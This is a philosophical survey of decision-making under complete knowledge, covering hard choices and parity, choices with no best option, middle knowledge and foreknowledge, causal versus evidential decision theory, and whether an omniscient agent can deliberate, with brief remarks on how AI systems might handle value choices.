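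Broome once supported this view with a general principle. If X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. He prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which could be true only if France were definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. He still favours vagueness, partly because it can explain why leaving seems to become steadily more attractive as the journey gets easier.

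Chang objects that if hard choices were hard only because of vagueness, it would always be reasonable to settle them arbitrarily, yet tossing a coin between two careers seems wrong. One could reply that people avoid the coin because the stakes are high and more thought might turn up something relevant, but this wouldn't explain why an agent that already knows everything relevant should avoid it. If Broome is right, such an agent may have no better option than to pick arbitrarily.

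Chang herself thinks the options in a hard choice are "on a par". They can be compared, since a thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a large slice of pie, but the difference between a normal bowl of sorbet and a normal slice of pie favours neither. She argues that people can then create a new reason by committing themselves to something that one option offers. If two people can't rank philosophy and law as careers, the one who commits to intellectual excitement has most reason to become a philosopher, and the one who commits to financial security has most reason to become a lawyer. People can also "drift" into a career because it is easy or will please their parents. Chang thinks this is rational too, although drifters don't commit themselves to what they do.

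If Chang is right, two agents with the same complete knowledge could correctly make different decisions. But it is hard to say how committing differs from just picking. Nothing about the careers favours committing to excitement over security, or they wouldn't have been on a par. The main difference seems to be that a commitment gives the agent new reasons in later choices. The shopper who picks a can of soup has no new reason to take the same brand tomorrow, but the new philosopher has a reason that also bears on which subjects to study and which jobs to apply for. Chang allows that people can withdraw a commitment at any time, but the new reasons hold while it lasts.

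### Hard choices for AI systems

Chang thinks AI systems should recognise hard choices and put them to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that a machine may toss a coin between options that are uncertain or incomparable, but that when options are on a par, how they compare never justifies a coin toss. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her one-year project, which uses simplified models. If two job candidates were on a par, for example, the system would ask the hiring committee which values matter most, and the answer would also affect how it ranked later candidates. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she argued that forcing such options into a ranking distorts people's values. She thinks acting on that distortion at scale leads to misalignment, where AI systems pursue something other than what people value.

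Wang doubts that asking people will always work. A self-driving car may face many hard choices during one trip, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Wang doesn't think picking at random would resolve a hard choice, because the agent must form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. People can do this by reconsidering their aims. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI systems do the same, since people design even the methods by which self-modifying systems change. A system that could revise its aims in this way might adopt aims that people don't share. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise conclude that Chang's account of commitment doesn't apply to robots.

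If they are right, a fully informed AI system would have to pick in cases where a person could decide. The difference would be real, but it would come from the system's fixed aims rather than its knowledge.

### No best option

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves with age forever, and asked when its owner should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle from his 1983 article. Suppose the owner will live forever and knows how good the wine will be on every day. Whichever day they consider, the next day would be better. But if they always wait, they never drink the wine, which is worse than drinking it today. The owner can rank all the options without ties, but none is best. This can happen only with infinitely many options, because any finite list that an agent can fully rank has at least one top option.

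The seriousness of the problem depends on how the wine improves. Suppose its quality on day n is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. On day 1,000 the quality is 0.999, so waiting longer would add less than 0.001, and the owner may reasonably decide that this is not worth the wait. If the quality is instead n, it rises without limit, and no day is close to the best. The owner can still set a standard, such as wine good enough for a wedding, but a higher standard would always have led to a better bottle.

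Philosophers of religion have debated a similar problem about God, who would know every possible world and have many to choose from. Gottfried Leibniz held that God necessarily creates the best one. God then seems unable to do anything else, which resembles the economists' argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, Leibniz thought that an agent could be free even if its choice was determined, while his correspondent Samuel Clarke thought that freedom required the power to choose otherwise. In *Can God Be Free?*, Rowe argues that if there is a best world that God can create, God isn't free to create any other. He also argues that if there is a better world for every world God could create, no perfect God can have created any.

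Adams (1972) argues that God need not create the best world. On his view, God has no obligation to creatures who never exist, so God doesn't wrong them by creating a less excellent world than theirs. Adams adds that a gracious God may love creatures who aren't the best possible. In a later book, Rowe replies that God could be gracious and still create the best world, according to Richmond's review. If Adams is right, even an agent that knows which option is best may have good reason to choose another.

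Rowe's argument about endlessly better worlds assumes that a being that could have done better isn't perfect. Applied to the wine, this would mean blaming the owner whichever day they drank it, even though no owner could avoid the blame. Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, in *God and Possible Worlds*, survey replies to Rowe in which God selects at random, including work by Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder. On such a view, God could set a minimum standard and take any world that meets it. But a being with a higher standard might seem better still, which brings back the original problem. Leftow (2005), in *No best world*, instead appeals to free will. If creatures act freely, how good a world turns out to be depends partly on them, so its creator may not be at fault if a better one was possible.

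The wine's owner therefore has a real decision to make about when to stop waiting. They can have reasons to think ten days is too few, and can weigh the wedding against a later occasion. Once they have set a standard, the exact day is usually an arbitrary pick.

### Where values come from

Even a single best option is best only by some standard. Suppose another traveller has the same table of routes but cares only about catching a train in 25 minutes. This traveller should take Route B, which gives a 0.7 chance of catching the train, while Route A gives none. The two travellers should take different routes even though they agree about every fact.

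Agents can also agree about how good each outcome is but disagree about risk. If the bridge were open with probability 0.8, a traveller who compares average travel times would take Route B, while one who compares worst-case times would take Route A, because Route B might take an hour. With conditional foreknowledge, this disagreement would no longer matter because neither traveller would face any risk, but their choice would still depend on wanting a short trip.

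Some philosophers have tried to derive values from knowledge. On a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew everything about the lives open to you. A comment in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service compares this with colour. Just as something is yellow if it would look yellow to the right sort of person under the right conditions, a life is good for you if it would look good to you when you were well informed. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says part of the appeal is that the account connects a person's good to something in that person, which may explain why people normally care about their own good. If the account were correct, an agent might be able to get its values from complete knowledge.

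Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, object that no single person could have the knowledge these accounts require. Rosati considers choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life, or whether to work in the arts or in business. Each life would make us a different person, with different loves, hates and pleasures. To know what a life is like from within, we would have to see it as the person living it does, and it isn't clear that anyone could see all the lives this way at once.

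Sobel asks whether someone could learn what each life is like by living them in turn. Their memories of earlier lives would change the later ones, so they could never learn what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community and know nothing else. They might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear whether they would then have one settled view of them all. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's conclusion that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy also reports a related objection that the wishes of such an idealised self would have no authority over the actual person.

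A supporter of the account can reply that it doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If a fully informed person couldn't rank a life in the arts against one in business, perhaps neither is better, and a good theory should leave the question open. Another reply is that an agent with greater abilities than ours, perhaps an AI system, might understand what a life is like without living it. But the more its mind differed from ours, the less reason we would have to take its preferences as a guide to our own good, so this reply strengthens the objection about authority.

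An AI system that knew every outcome would still need a source for its values and its attitude to risk. If its builders fixed them, the builders made that decision, and the system would only have to pick when those values left options tied. If it could reconsider its values, it would have to decide what to care about, and its knowledge of outcomes wouldn't settle that.

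## Deciding when the outcome is already known

An agent whose values are fixed may know which outcome each option would bring, and may even know which outcome will happen. Theologians have argued about both kinds of knowledge for centuries because they wanted to know how a God who foresees everything could still make plans. Decision theorists later came to similar questions by imagining gamblers with crystal balls.

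### Molina's order of knowledge

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit theologian, tried to explain how God could plan history in detail and leave people free, in the sense that nothing before a person's choice settles what it will be. He arranged what God knows around God's decision to create a world:

1. *Natural knowledge* covers what must be true and what could happen.
2. *Middle knowledge* covers what any possible person would freely do in any possible situation.
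3. God decides which people and situations to create.
4. *Free knowledge* covers what will actually happen.

These are steps in an explanation and take no time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* illustrates the second step with the question of whether Aristotle would still have started his school at the Lyceum if he had never been Plato's student. According to Reasonable Faith's *misconceptions about middle knowledge*, such a fact counts as middle knowledge only if it could have been otherwise and is true prior to God's decision. If God's decision made it true, it would belong to the last step instead.

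The traveller with conditional foreknowledge fits this order. It has the table of routes, learns that Route B would take 20 minutes today, chooses Route B, and therefore knows that it will cross the town in 20 minutes. It knows every possible future before it decides, but knowing the actual future can't make the decision unnecessary, because it gets that knowledge only by deciding. This order works only if the second step leaves out the agent's own choice. Molina's second step does, since it covers what creatures would do and not what God would do.

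The main objection, which also arose with the coin that nobody tosses, is that there may be no facts of the second kind. Suppose a keeper opens the bridge only when a traveller asks, and is free to refuse. If the traveller takes Route A, nobody asks, and it is hard to see what could make it true that the keeper would have opened the bridge if asked. The keeper's character and circumstances can't make it true, because a free keeper could have gone either way, and the keeper took no action that could make it true. God's decision can't either, because Molina puts these facts before it.

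Some critics add that if such facts existed before people made any choices, people wouldn't be free. The philosopher Robert Koons describes these facts as infallible predictions of what free creatures would do, and he recommends that Molina's followers revise the theory to solve this problem.

Molina's followers can reply that we rely on claims like these all the time. For example, we may be confident that a friend would have lent us money if we had asked. But perhaps we know only that the friend very probably would have. If so, the most anyone could know about what the keeper would do is a probability, such as 0.7. The traveller would then have to compare averages again, and would take Route A. The objection therefore limits how much an agent could know about other free agents, but an agent that knew less would still have a decision to make. The objection also does not apply if earlier causes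 determine what people do, because those causes would then determine what the keeper would do.

### Foreseeing a bad trip

Now suppose the traveller knows before setting out that today's trip will take 60 minutes. Only Route B with the bridge shut takes that long, and Route A would take 30. A traveller who wants a short trip and can act on this knowledge would take Route A and arrive in 30 minutes. The foresight would then be false, so it was never knowledge. It follows that no such traveller can foresee a 60-minute trip. (A machine built to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts causes the same trouble deliberately.)

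*The principle of satisfying foreknowledge*, an online forum post, generalises the point. If an agent maximises expected utility and knows its future, that future must be one it couldn't expect to improve by acting differently. Such an agent could therefore foresee itself taking the 20-minute trip but not the 60-minute one. Other agents could foresee the longer trip and still take it, because they might not believe the forecast, be unable to change course, or be too weak-willed to act on what they know. People often foresee their own failures of will, such as sleeping through a meeting.

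The principle doesn't determine which future an agent will foresee. Suppose the bridge is open one morning, and a traveller can foresee how long the trip will take but has no other news. If it foresees 20 minutes, it infers that the bridge is open, takes Route B and arrives in 20 minutes. If it foresees 30 minutes, it learns nothing about the bridge, takes Route A because Route B averages 32 minutes, and arrives in 30 minutes. Either forecast would come true, and nothing the traveller knows or wants explains why it gets one forecast rather than the other. In the first case, the explanation is also circular. The traveller takes Route B because it foresees a 20-minute trip, and foresees a 20-minute trip because it takes Route B.

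Circles like this are behind a dispute about *simple foreknowledge*, which is knowledge of what will happen without middle knowledge. Critics argue that God can't use simple foreknowledge to decide what to do, because what God foresees already includes the results of what God does. This is a good objection when the foreseen event depends on the decision, as the length of the trip does, but it is weaker when the event doesn't. A traveller who foresees that the bridge will be shut at noon can use this to choose Route A, since the bridge will be shut whichever route the traveller takes. But to use foreknowledge safely, the agent has to separate the facts that depend on its choice from those that don't. It then uses the facts that don't depend on its choice to decide, and learns the others by deciding, which is close to Molina's order.

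Philosophers have used similar reasoning to argue that an effect can't come before its cause. According to this "bilking argument", anyone who saw the effect first could step in and prevent the cause. *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* points out that loops in which events help to cause themselves are less like science fiction than they seem. Physicists had to take them seriously after Kurt Gödel found a solution to the equations of general relativity that allows them.

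If foresight came from such a loop, something would have to go wrong whenever a traveller tried to prevent the foreseen outcome. The car might break down on the way to Route A. The philosopher Huw Price once argued that time travel is improbable because it would need too many such coincidences. But in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, Price (2026) accepts his critics' reply that this argument assumes its own conclusion, since the coincidences may be unlikely only by the standards of a world without time travel.

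### Causal and evidential decision theory

The formula for expected utility weights each outcome by P_A(o), its probability if the agent takes option A. Decision theorists disagree about what "if" means here:

- In *evidential decision theory*, P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent takes A.
- In *causal decision theory*, P_A(o) is the probability that the outcome would result if the agent were to take A.

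As Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an option's value in the first theory depends on what the option indicates about the outcomes, and in the second on what the agent believes it causes. The two theories usually agree, because an option that causes an outcome is normally also evidence for it. They disagree in Newcomb's problem. In the version Price (2011) gives in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, you may take a closed box, and you may also take $1,000 beside it. Satan has put $1,000,000 in the box if he predicted that you would leave the $1,000, and nothing if he predicted that you would take it. His predictions are right 99% of the time.

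Leaving the $1,000 is good evidence that the box is full. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the box is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. But Satan has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice can't change what is in it. Taking the extra money makes you $1,000 richer whatever probability you give to the box being full, so under causal decision theory you should take both.

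### A bet against a crystal ball

Philosophers use "crystal ball" for anything in the present that carries information about a still undetermined part of the future. *No Crystal Balls* (Spencer, 2020) gives the examples of magical tea leaves and the brains of time travellers. Such information can conflict with the chances. In an example from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if it lands heads. Before you decide, a reliable oracle who has seen the future tells you that the coin will land tails.

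| | Heads | Tails | Average by the chances | Result the oracle foresees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +$100 | −$50 | +$25 | −$50 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under evidential decision theory, you should refuse the bet because, given all your evidence, betting means losing $50. Causal decision theory's verdict depends on the probability that the coin would land heads if you bet. If this probability is the coin's chance of landing heads, you should take the bet whatever the oracle tells you, which is terrible advice. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended a version of causal decision theory in 1981, thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and set them aside.

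Spencer's solution is to deny that crystal balls are possible. He wants to defend the principle that rational people always match their beliefs to the present chances, and a crystal ball would be a counterexample. According to Gallow, Spencer holds that if you know the coin will land tails, the chance of heads is already zero. The 50% in the story is then a mistake, and causal decision theory gives the right answer once we correct it.

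One objection is that a person could reasonably believe they had a crystal ball even if crystal balls were impossible, and would still need advice. Spencer could reply that this person should also believe that the coin isn't really fair. But that makes the coin's chance of landing heads depend on whether somebody has foreseen the toss, which is odd if chance is a feature of the coin and the throw. Spencer's defence also covers only this problem. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer (2021) rejects the theory on the separate ground that its followers' preferences violate a principle he thinks rational preferences satisfy.

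Price draws the opposite lesson from a similar bet. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. You win $100 if you correctly bet on heads and $50 if you correctly bet on tails. Satan then truthfully tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. If you use the fair coin's 50% chance, betting on heads is worth $50 on average and betting on tails $25. If you use Satan's 99% figure, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50.

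Lewis believed that reliable news about how a chance event turns out should override its chance, and here that favours betting on tails. But if you may also decline to bet, Satan's figure only tells you what happens if you bet, and Lewis's decision theory ignores what your own act indicates about things it doesn't cause. The theory then seems to leave you with the 50% chance, which favours betting on heads. Price finds it implausible that being allowed to turn down free money could change which bet is right.

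Price's remedy is to understand causes through their role in decisions. On this view, an outcome causally depends on an act if an expert deciding whether to perform the act would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. The two decision theories then agree. In Newcomb's problem, both imply that you should take only the closed box, because your choice counts as a cause of what Satan put in it earlier. He adds that people may keep the ordinary idea of a cause, but that rational choice then follows the evidence rather than causes.

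This seems to confuse correlation with causation. If a gene made people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, giving up smoking wouldn't remove the gene. Price agrees, but answers that a smoker who feels the urge to smoke already has the evidence about the gene, so the decision adds no more. That is convincing for people who know their own urges. Lewis objected that decision theory should also guide people who don't know themselves so well, and Price's answer helps them less.

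### Whether foreknowledge is a new problem

Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory. By foreknowledge he means knowledge of the future that future events have caused. He accepts that the coin in his example has a 50% chance of landing tails, but denies that causal decision theorists should use that probability. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Most people would agree that you would have won if you had bet, not that you would have had only a 50% chance of winning, because your bet wouldn't have affected the coin. Gallow concludes that an agent should hold fixed everything that its choice doesn't affect. In his example, the coin will land tails whether or not you bet, so betting would lose you $50.

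The answer is simple and doesn't require any change in the chances or in what "cause" means, but it depends on the bet having no effect on the coin. If placing the bet delayed the toss by a second, the coin would fly slightly differently. The oracle has foreseen only the toss that will actually happen. If you are going to refuse the bet, placing it would have led to a different toss, with an even chance of heads.

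Your *act credence* for betting, c, is the probability you give to choosing to bet. The bet is worth −50 × c + 25 × (1 − c), or 25 − 75c dollars. If c is more than one third, you should refuse, but as you become sure that you will refuse, c falls and the bet looks good again. Gallow derives the same formula for the original bet from a weaker rule, which holds the result of the toss fixed only if you actually bet. He accepts this rule but thinks it isn't enough, because someone who refuses the bet still knows that the coin will land tails. So he also holds fixed everything the choice doesn't affect. But a bet that delays the toss affects the toss, so the advice again changes as c changes.

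Gallow accepts that causal decision theory gives unstable advice when a foreseen result depends on the choice, but he replies that it also does so without foreknowledge. In an older example, Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for you there. The surer you are of going to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. Death can make this prediction by understanding you well, without any information from the future. Gallow considers the instability a real fault, because an act shouldn't stop being permissible as soon as someone chooses it. In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, he discusses a proposed replacement that gives stable advice. If his argument succeeds, it shows that foreknowledge adds no new fault, but not that causal decision theory can handle every case of foreknowledge.

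In one of these cases, a pauper is about to go into battle and could spend their life savings on armour. The chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without. An oracle tells the pauper that they will survive. Surviving with the savings has a utility of 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0. Under evidential decision theory, the pauper should keep the money, because they will survive either way and 11 is more than 10. Under Gallow's causal theory, buying the armour is worth 9 + c and not buying it is worth 11 − 9c, where c is now the pauper's act credence for buying. The pauper should therefore buy the armour if they think they probably will, and keep the money if they are nearly sure they won't buy it.

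Gallow warns the pauper against reasoning that they will survive whatever they do. The oracle foresaw only that the pauper would survive, and if the pauper buys the armour, it is probably what saves them. His warning has some support, because an oracle who is always right would have good news for 90% of the paupers who buy armour whatever they hear, but for only 10% of those who never buy it. A pauper who would respond to good news by saving the money could hear it only if they were going to survive without armour. It is therefore better to be a pauper who buys armour regardless, although someone who has already heard the good news gains nothing from having been that kind of person.

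Gallow's argument is less effective against people who already doubt causal decision theory. In another of his examples, one of two Christmas gifts contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a sticker on your own gift or on your sister's, and the oracle says the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Gallow thinks it makes no difference where you put the sticker. Anyone who could see inside the gifts would think you were wasting your money if you paid $90 to put it on your own. But he assumes that the sticker can't affect what Santa already put in the gifts. Price would deny this, because on his view your choice does count as a cause of what the gifts contain. Their disagreement is about what causation is, and examples with oracles can't settle that.

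The traveller who foresees a 60-minute trip is in a similar position to the chooser in Gallow's last example. You can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that you will take the $1. Gallow's advice is to take the $100 anyway. If you did, either the oracle would have been wrong or you would have misremembered what it said. If you take the $1, you knew that you would, but it wasn't inevitable, because you could have thought again and chosen the $100. This is good advice for people, who can always doubt an oracle or their own memory. An agent that was completely certain of its foresight would have no such doubts and would give taking the $100 a probability of zero. Philosophers dispute whether it could deliberate about the choice at all. But an agent that always acts on its best reasons would never foresee itself taking the $1 or the 60-minute trip.

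## Deciding what one already expects to do

Many philosophers have held that an agent cannot deliberate about whether to do something it already knows it will do. This limit rarely affects people, who seldom know in advance how they will choose, but it would apply to every choice made by an agent with full foreknowledge. It might also apply to an agent with only the table of possibilities. For example, a traveller that knows Route A is better on average, and that it always takes the better route, can infer that it will take Route A.

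### Deliberating, deciding and acting

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart accepted a version of this rule in a 1958 article on decision and certainty, and Carl Ginet did so in 1962. Richard Taylor applied it to God in 1964, arguing that God could never deliberate if he foresaw everything he was going to do.

Losing the ability to deliberate might not matter much. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, notes that Descartes accepted that a being who always sees clearly what is good doesn't deliberate. Such a being could still decide, just as a person may see at once that a 20-minute trip is better than a 30-minute one and set off. Hunt therefore separates the rule about deliberating from two starker rules, which say that nobody can decide to do, or intentionally do, what they already know they will do. If the rule about acting were true, a God with foreknowledge wouldn't be an agent.

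Tomis Kapitan argued in 1991 that an omniscient agent can't act. On his account, an agent acts by forming an intention, and it can form one only if it thinks its alternatives are open. An alternative is open only if the agent's beliefs don't settle whether the agent will take it. An omniscient agent's beliefs settle everything it will ever do, so it has no open alternatives and can't form an intention.

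### A perfectly rational agent that knows everything

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, uses the rule about deliberating to argue that no agent could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. His argument begins with three premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent can't deliberate about whether to do something it knows it will do.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible act.
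3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible act, whether it will do it.
4. So no agent is both perfectly rational and omniscient.

He argues against a theory of what people have reason to do, which the philosopher Michael Smith and others defend. On this theory, you ought to do whatever a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would do, or would advise you to do. If no such version of you is possible, its advice can't explain anything.

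Baker sees that his opening premise is too strong, because somebody who has just decided to mow the lawn knows they will mow it, and knows this through deliberating. Knowing what one will do could make deliberation pointless only if the knowledge is certain and comes from some other source, such as a brain scan, an oracle or one's own track record. A writer may know from experience that they won't finish a paper without a deadline, but thinking about the reasons to finish might lead them to do so this time.

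So Baker revises the premise to say that an agent can't rationally deliberate about an act if it is certain, on grounds other than its own deliberation, that it will perform the act. He thinks an omniscient agent is always certain in this way. Even if it has deliberated, it can also predict the act from its own psychology and the laws of nature, or infer it from later events. It has no doubts, because it knows that it is omniscient and therefore that any evidence against its beliefs is misleading.

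This still rests on the intuition that deliberating would be pointless. Hunt objected to Kapitan that such intuitions confuse "I will do this" with "I can't do anything else", which is the mistake fatalists make. Baker replies that an omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist and would be right to. His proof can be put in terms of a traveller that is certain it will take Route A:

1. The traveller is certain that it will take Route A, and that it will do so because it decides to.
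2. It can't give up these beliefs by choice. No rational agent abandons a certainty, and it didn't get these beliefs by making a decision that it could now reverse.
3. A perfectly rational agent can't decide to do one thing while it remains certain that it will do another.
4. So the traveller can't decide to take Route B.
5. It could then end up on Route B only by luck, and in fact it doesn't. So taking Route A is inevitable for it.

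One may object to the third step because irrational decisions are possible, even if a rational agent never makes them. Baker answers that people can't become inconsistent just by deciding to. Inconsistency requires some defect, such as wishful thinking or poor self-control, and a perfectly rational agent has none.

This answer seems to prove too much, because it also applies to a traveller that has no foreknowledge but has worked out from the table that Route A is better. That traveller, too, could decide on Route B only through some defect. If that made Route A inevitable, every perfectly rational agent that knew its best option would be a fatalist about it. Baker could reply that this traveller rules out Route B by deliberating, while the omniscient one has a belief that rules it out independently of its deliberation. That is a real difference, but it makes the problem the source of the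 agent's certainty rather than whether the agent could decide otherwise.

Others reject the second premise, arguing that people may deliberate only to correct their mistakes, so an agent that makes none would have no need to deliberate. Baker responds that deliberation is a rational ability, so a perfectly rational agent must at least be capable of it. He adds that Smith's theory relies on this ability to explain why an ideal agent's desires are rational. His reply is more convincing against Smith's theory than against omniscient agents in general. Baker allows that some defenses of an omniscient agent may work, though not for theories like Smith's.

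Such an agent might, for example, set aside what it knows about its own choice, much as a teacher grading an essay ignores what music the student likes. Baker says this makes sense for the teacher because the information is irrelevant or might mislead. Smith can't give the same explanation for the ideal agent, because on his theory the agent's choices determine what is relevant, but a theorist with a different account of reasons could.

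The agent might also make all its decisions first and become omniscient afterwards. Baker objects that it would then have decided without knowing the consequences. That is a problem for an agent that starts out knowing little. But in Molina's order of knowledge, God is ignorant only of his own choice and what depends on it when he decides. The same is true of a traveller with conditional foreknowledge.

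### Whether an open choice requires ignorance

Hunt rejects two parts of Kapitan's argument. One is the claim that an agent must form its intentions at some point in time. Suppose a man takes an umbrella on his way out because he believes it is raining, wants to stay dry and plans to buy his wife a gift. He takes it intentionally because his act depends on these attitudes. If the handle had instead caught in his pocket, he would have taken the umbrella by accident. Whether an act is intentional doesn't depend on when the intention began, so God could always have had his intentions and never have known what he would do before intending it. By the same reasoning, an ideal agent could have intentions even if it was never undecided.

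Hunt also thinks an alternative can be open to someone who already knows whether they will take it. In his view, an open choice requires other beliefs. The man must believe that he would succeed if he tried to take the umbrella, which he wouldn't believe if he knew it was welded to the stand. He must believe that he won't have the umbrella unless he means to take it, which would be false if a servant always followed him with it. He must also believe that he can form the intention to take it, which he wouldn't believe if he had a crippling fear of umbrellas.

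Someone can have all these beliefs and still know what they will do. A teacher who has decided to fail a student believes that the student will fail, but only because of that decision, and that the decision can still be reversed. Denying this would be like arguing, as some people reportedly did during the bombing of London in 1940, that precautions were pointless because a bomb would either kill you or not. That argument overlooks that people may survive because of their precautions.

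A critic may object that the teacher has already decided, and that nobody can foresee a decision they haven't made. Hunt replies with a story from Alvin Goldman, in which a man finds a book whose predictions always come true. Its last prediction is that he will kill himself in five years. He believes it, but his life is going well and he has no intention of doing so. He forms that intention only after his circumstances get much worse. Believing that one will decide something is therefore different from deciding it.

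Hunt suggests that a choice is open as long as the agent's beliefs about the past don't settle it, even if its beliefs about the future do. On this view, a God who sees the future directly could still have open choices. The view helps less with a machine that predicts its own acts from complete knowledge of the present and of deterministic laws, because its beliefs about the past, together with those laws, settle what it will do. Baker's omniscient agent would have this kind of knowledge in a deterministic world. Hunt's argument is also about intentional action, and he leaves open whether an agent with foreknowledge could deliberate.

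### Certain but still undecided

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that being certain you will do something needn't prevent you from deciding to do it. She distinguishes the question of whether you will do something, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which you answer with reasons for and against the act. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you they will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them, your belief won't make you walk. If they want you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to, and you will decide for reasons such as wanting fresh air.

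She also distinguishes futures that are certain from those that are "impervious" to our efforts. Everyone will die eventually, whatever they decide, so we have to plan around it. A genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness may be equally beyond our control, although the result is uncertain. But for a woman who is sure she will marry her partner, the marriage still depends on her decision. It would be unreasonable for her to skip that decision just because she was certain of the outcome.

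An opponent may say that this woman is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi therefore imagines someone considering adopting a child, whose best friend is confident that they will. They trust the friend's judgment but haven't decided, because they don't yet see the reasons as the friend expects them to. As they come to see the force of those reasons, they don't need to forget what the friend said, and they may become even more confident that the friend knows them well.

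This example is a good answer to the claim that nobody can make a decision they are certain they will make. But the would-be parent has yet to learn how the reasons will look once they have thought them through. An omniscient traveller already knows this. It knows that Route B takes 20 minutes today, that Route A takes 30 and that it prefers the shorter trip. It might have nothing left to find out and still have to settle which way to go, since knowing that it will take Route B doesn't by itself make it do so.

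The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes between uncertainty that comes from ignorance and uncertainty that comes from not having decided. Information can remove ignorance, but the person who trusts their friend remains undecided until they make up their mind. If someone can be undecided without being ignorant, complete knowledge needn't prevent a decision. Kapitan would deny that this is possible, because he thinks an agent that knows what it will do has no open alternatives.

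Another view is that a decision is a kind of belief. Liu and Price (2019) report in *Heart of DARCness* that the philosopher David Velleman, and after him the decision theorist James Joyce, treat intentions as beliefs that justify themselves. Suppose you believe that you will get off the bus at the next stop, and this belief leads you to get off. The belief is then true because you have it. The belief that you will stay on would also make itself true, so you can't use evidence to choose between them, but you can choose the one that leads to the better outcome.

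If this is right, you can come to know what you will do by deciding to do it, and knowledge gained this way can't hinder the decision. Baker could agree, because he excludes knowledge that comes from deliberation. The problem remains for an agent that already has a complete prediction of its act from a brain scan, because the agent can no longer choose what to believe.

Knowing one's future decisions causes more trouble when those decisions are bad. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to write a review and has strong reasons to write it, but he knows he will put it off forever. Hieronymi thinks the professor should either find a way to make himself write it, such as a bet with a friend, or decline the invitation. The problem arises because he is unreliable, not because he can predict what he will do, so an agent that always acts on its best reasons wouldn't face it.

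### Probabilities for one's own acts

A system that knows only the possibilities needn't be certain of what it will do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that while it is deliberating, it shouldn't even have an act credence, such as a probability of 0.7 that it will take Route A. Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. Under the *weak thesis*, an agent choosing between options doesn't give any of them a probability of zero or one. Under the *strong thesis*, it doesn't give them any probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that the agent can still be certain that it will take one of its options, as long as it isn't certain which. He also allows an agent to predict its later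 choices as it would predict someone else's.

The main arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the highest price they would pay for a bet on it. If you would pay at most $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 when it rains, your probability of rain is 0.6. This method works because buying the bet doesn't affect the weather.

Suppose a bet costs $0.60 and returns $1 if you drink tea this morning. You might buy the bet, drink tea and make a profit of $0.40, even if you had been almost sure you would have coffee. The price you accept therefore doesn't measure how likely you thought you were to drink tea.

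It measures how much you mind drinking tea. Suppose coffee is worth $0.30 more to you than tea:

| Price | Return | Profit if you drink tea | Profit minus the loss of coffee | Buy the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $1 | $0.40 | +$0.10 | Yes |
| $0.80 | $1 | $0.20 | −$0.10 | No |
| $8 | $10 | $2 | +$1.70 | Yes |

The last two bets have the same odds, since both cost 80% of what they return. You would still buy only the larger one, because only that bet makes it worth giving up coffee. The odds determine whether you should buy a bet on rain, at least if the sums are small, but whether you should buy a bet on your own tea depends on the size of the profit. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, therefore implies that there is no fixed betting rate from which to infer a probability.

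Levi reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose a traveller prefers Route A, and someone offers it a bet that returns $1 if it takes that route. The traveller can guarantee a win by taking the route it already prefers, so it should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet. If the highest price it would pay equals its probability of taking Route A, it must be certain that it will take Route A. By the weak thesis, Route B is then no longer one of its options. The same argument works for any choice with a best option, so that option would always be the only one left.

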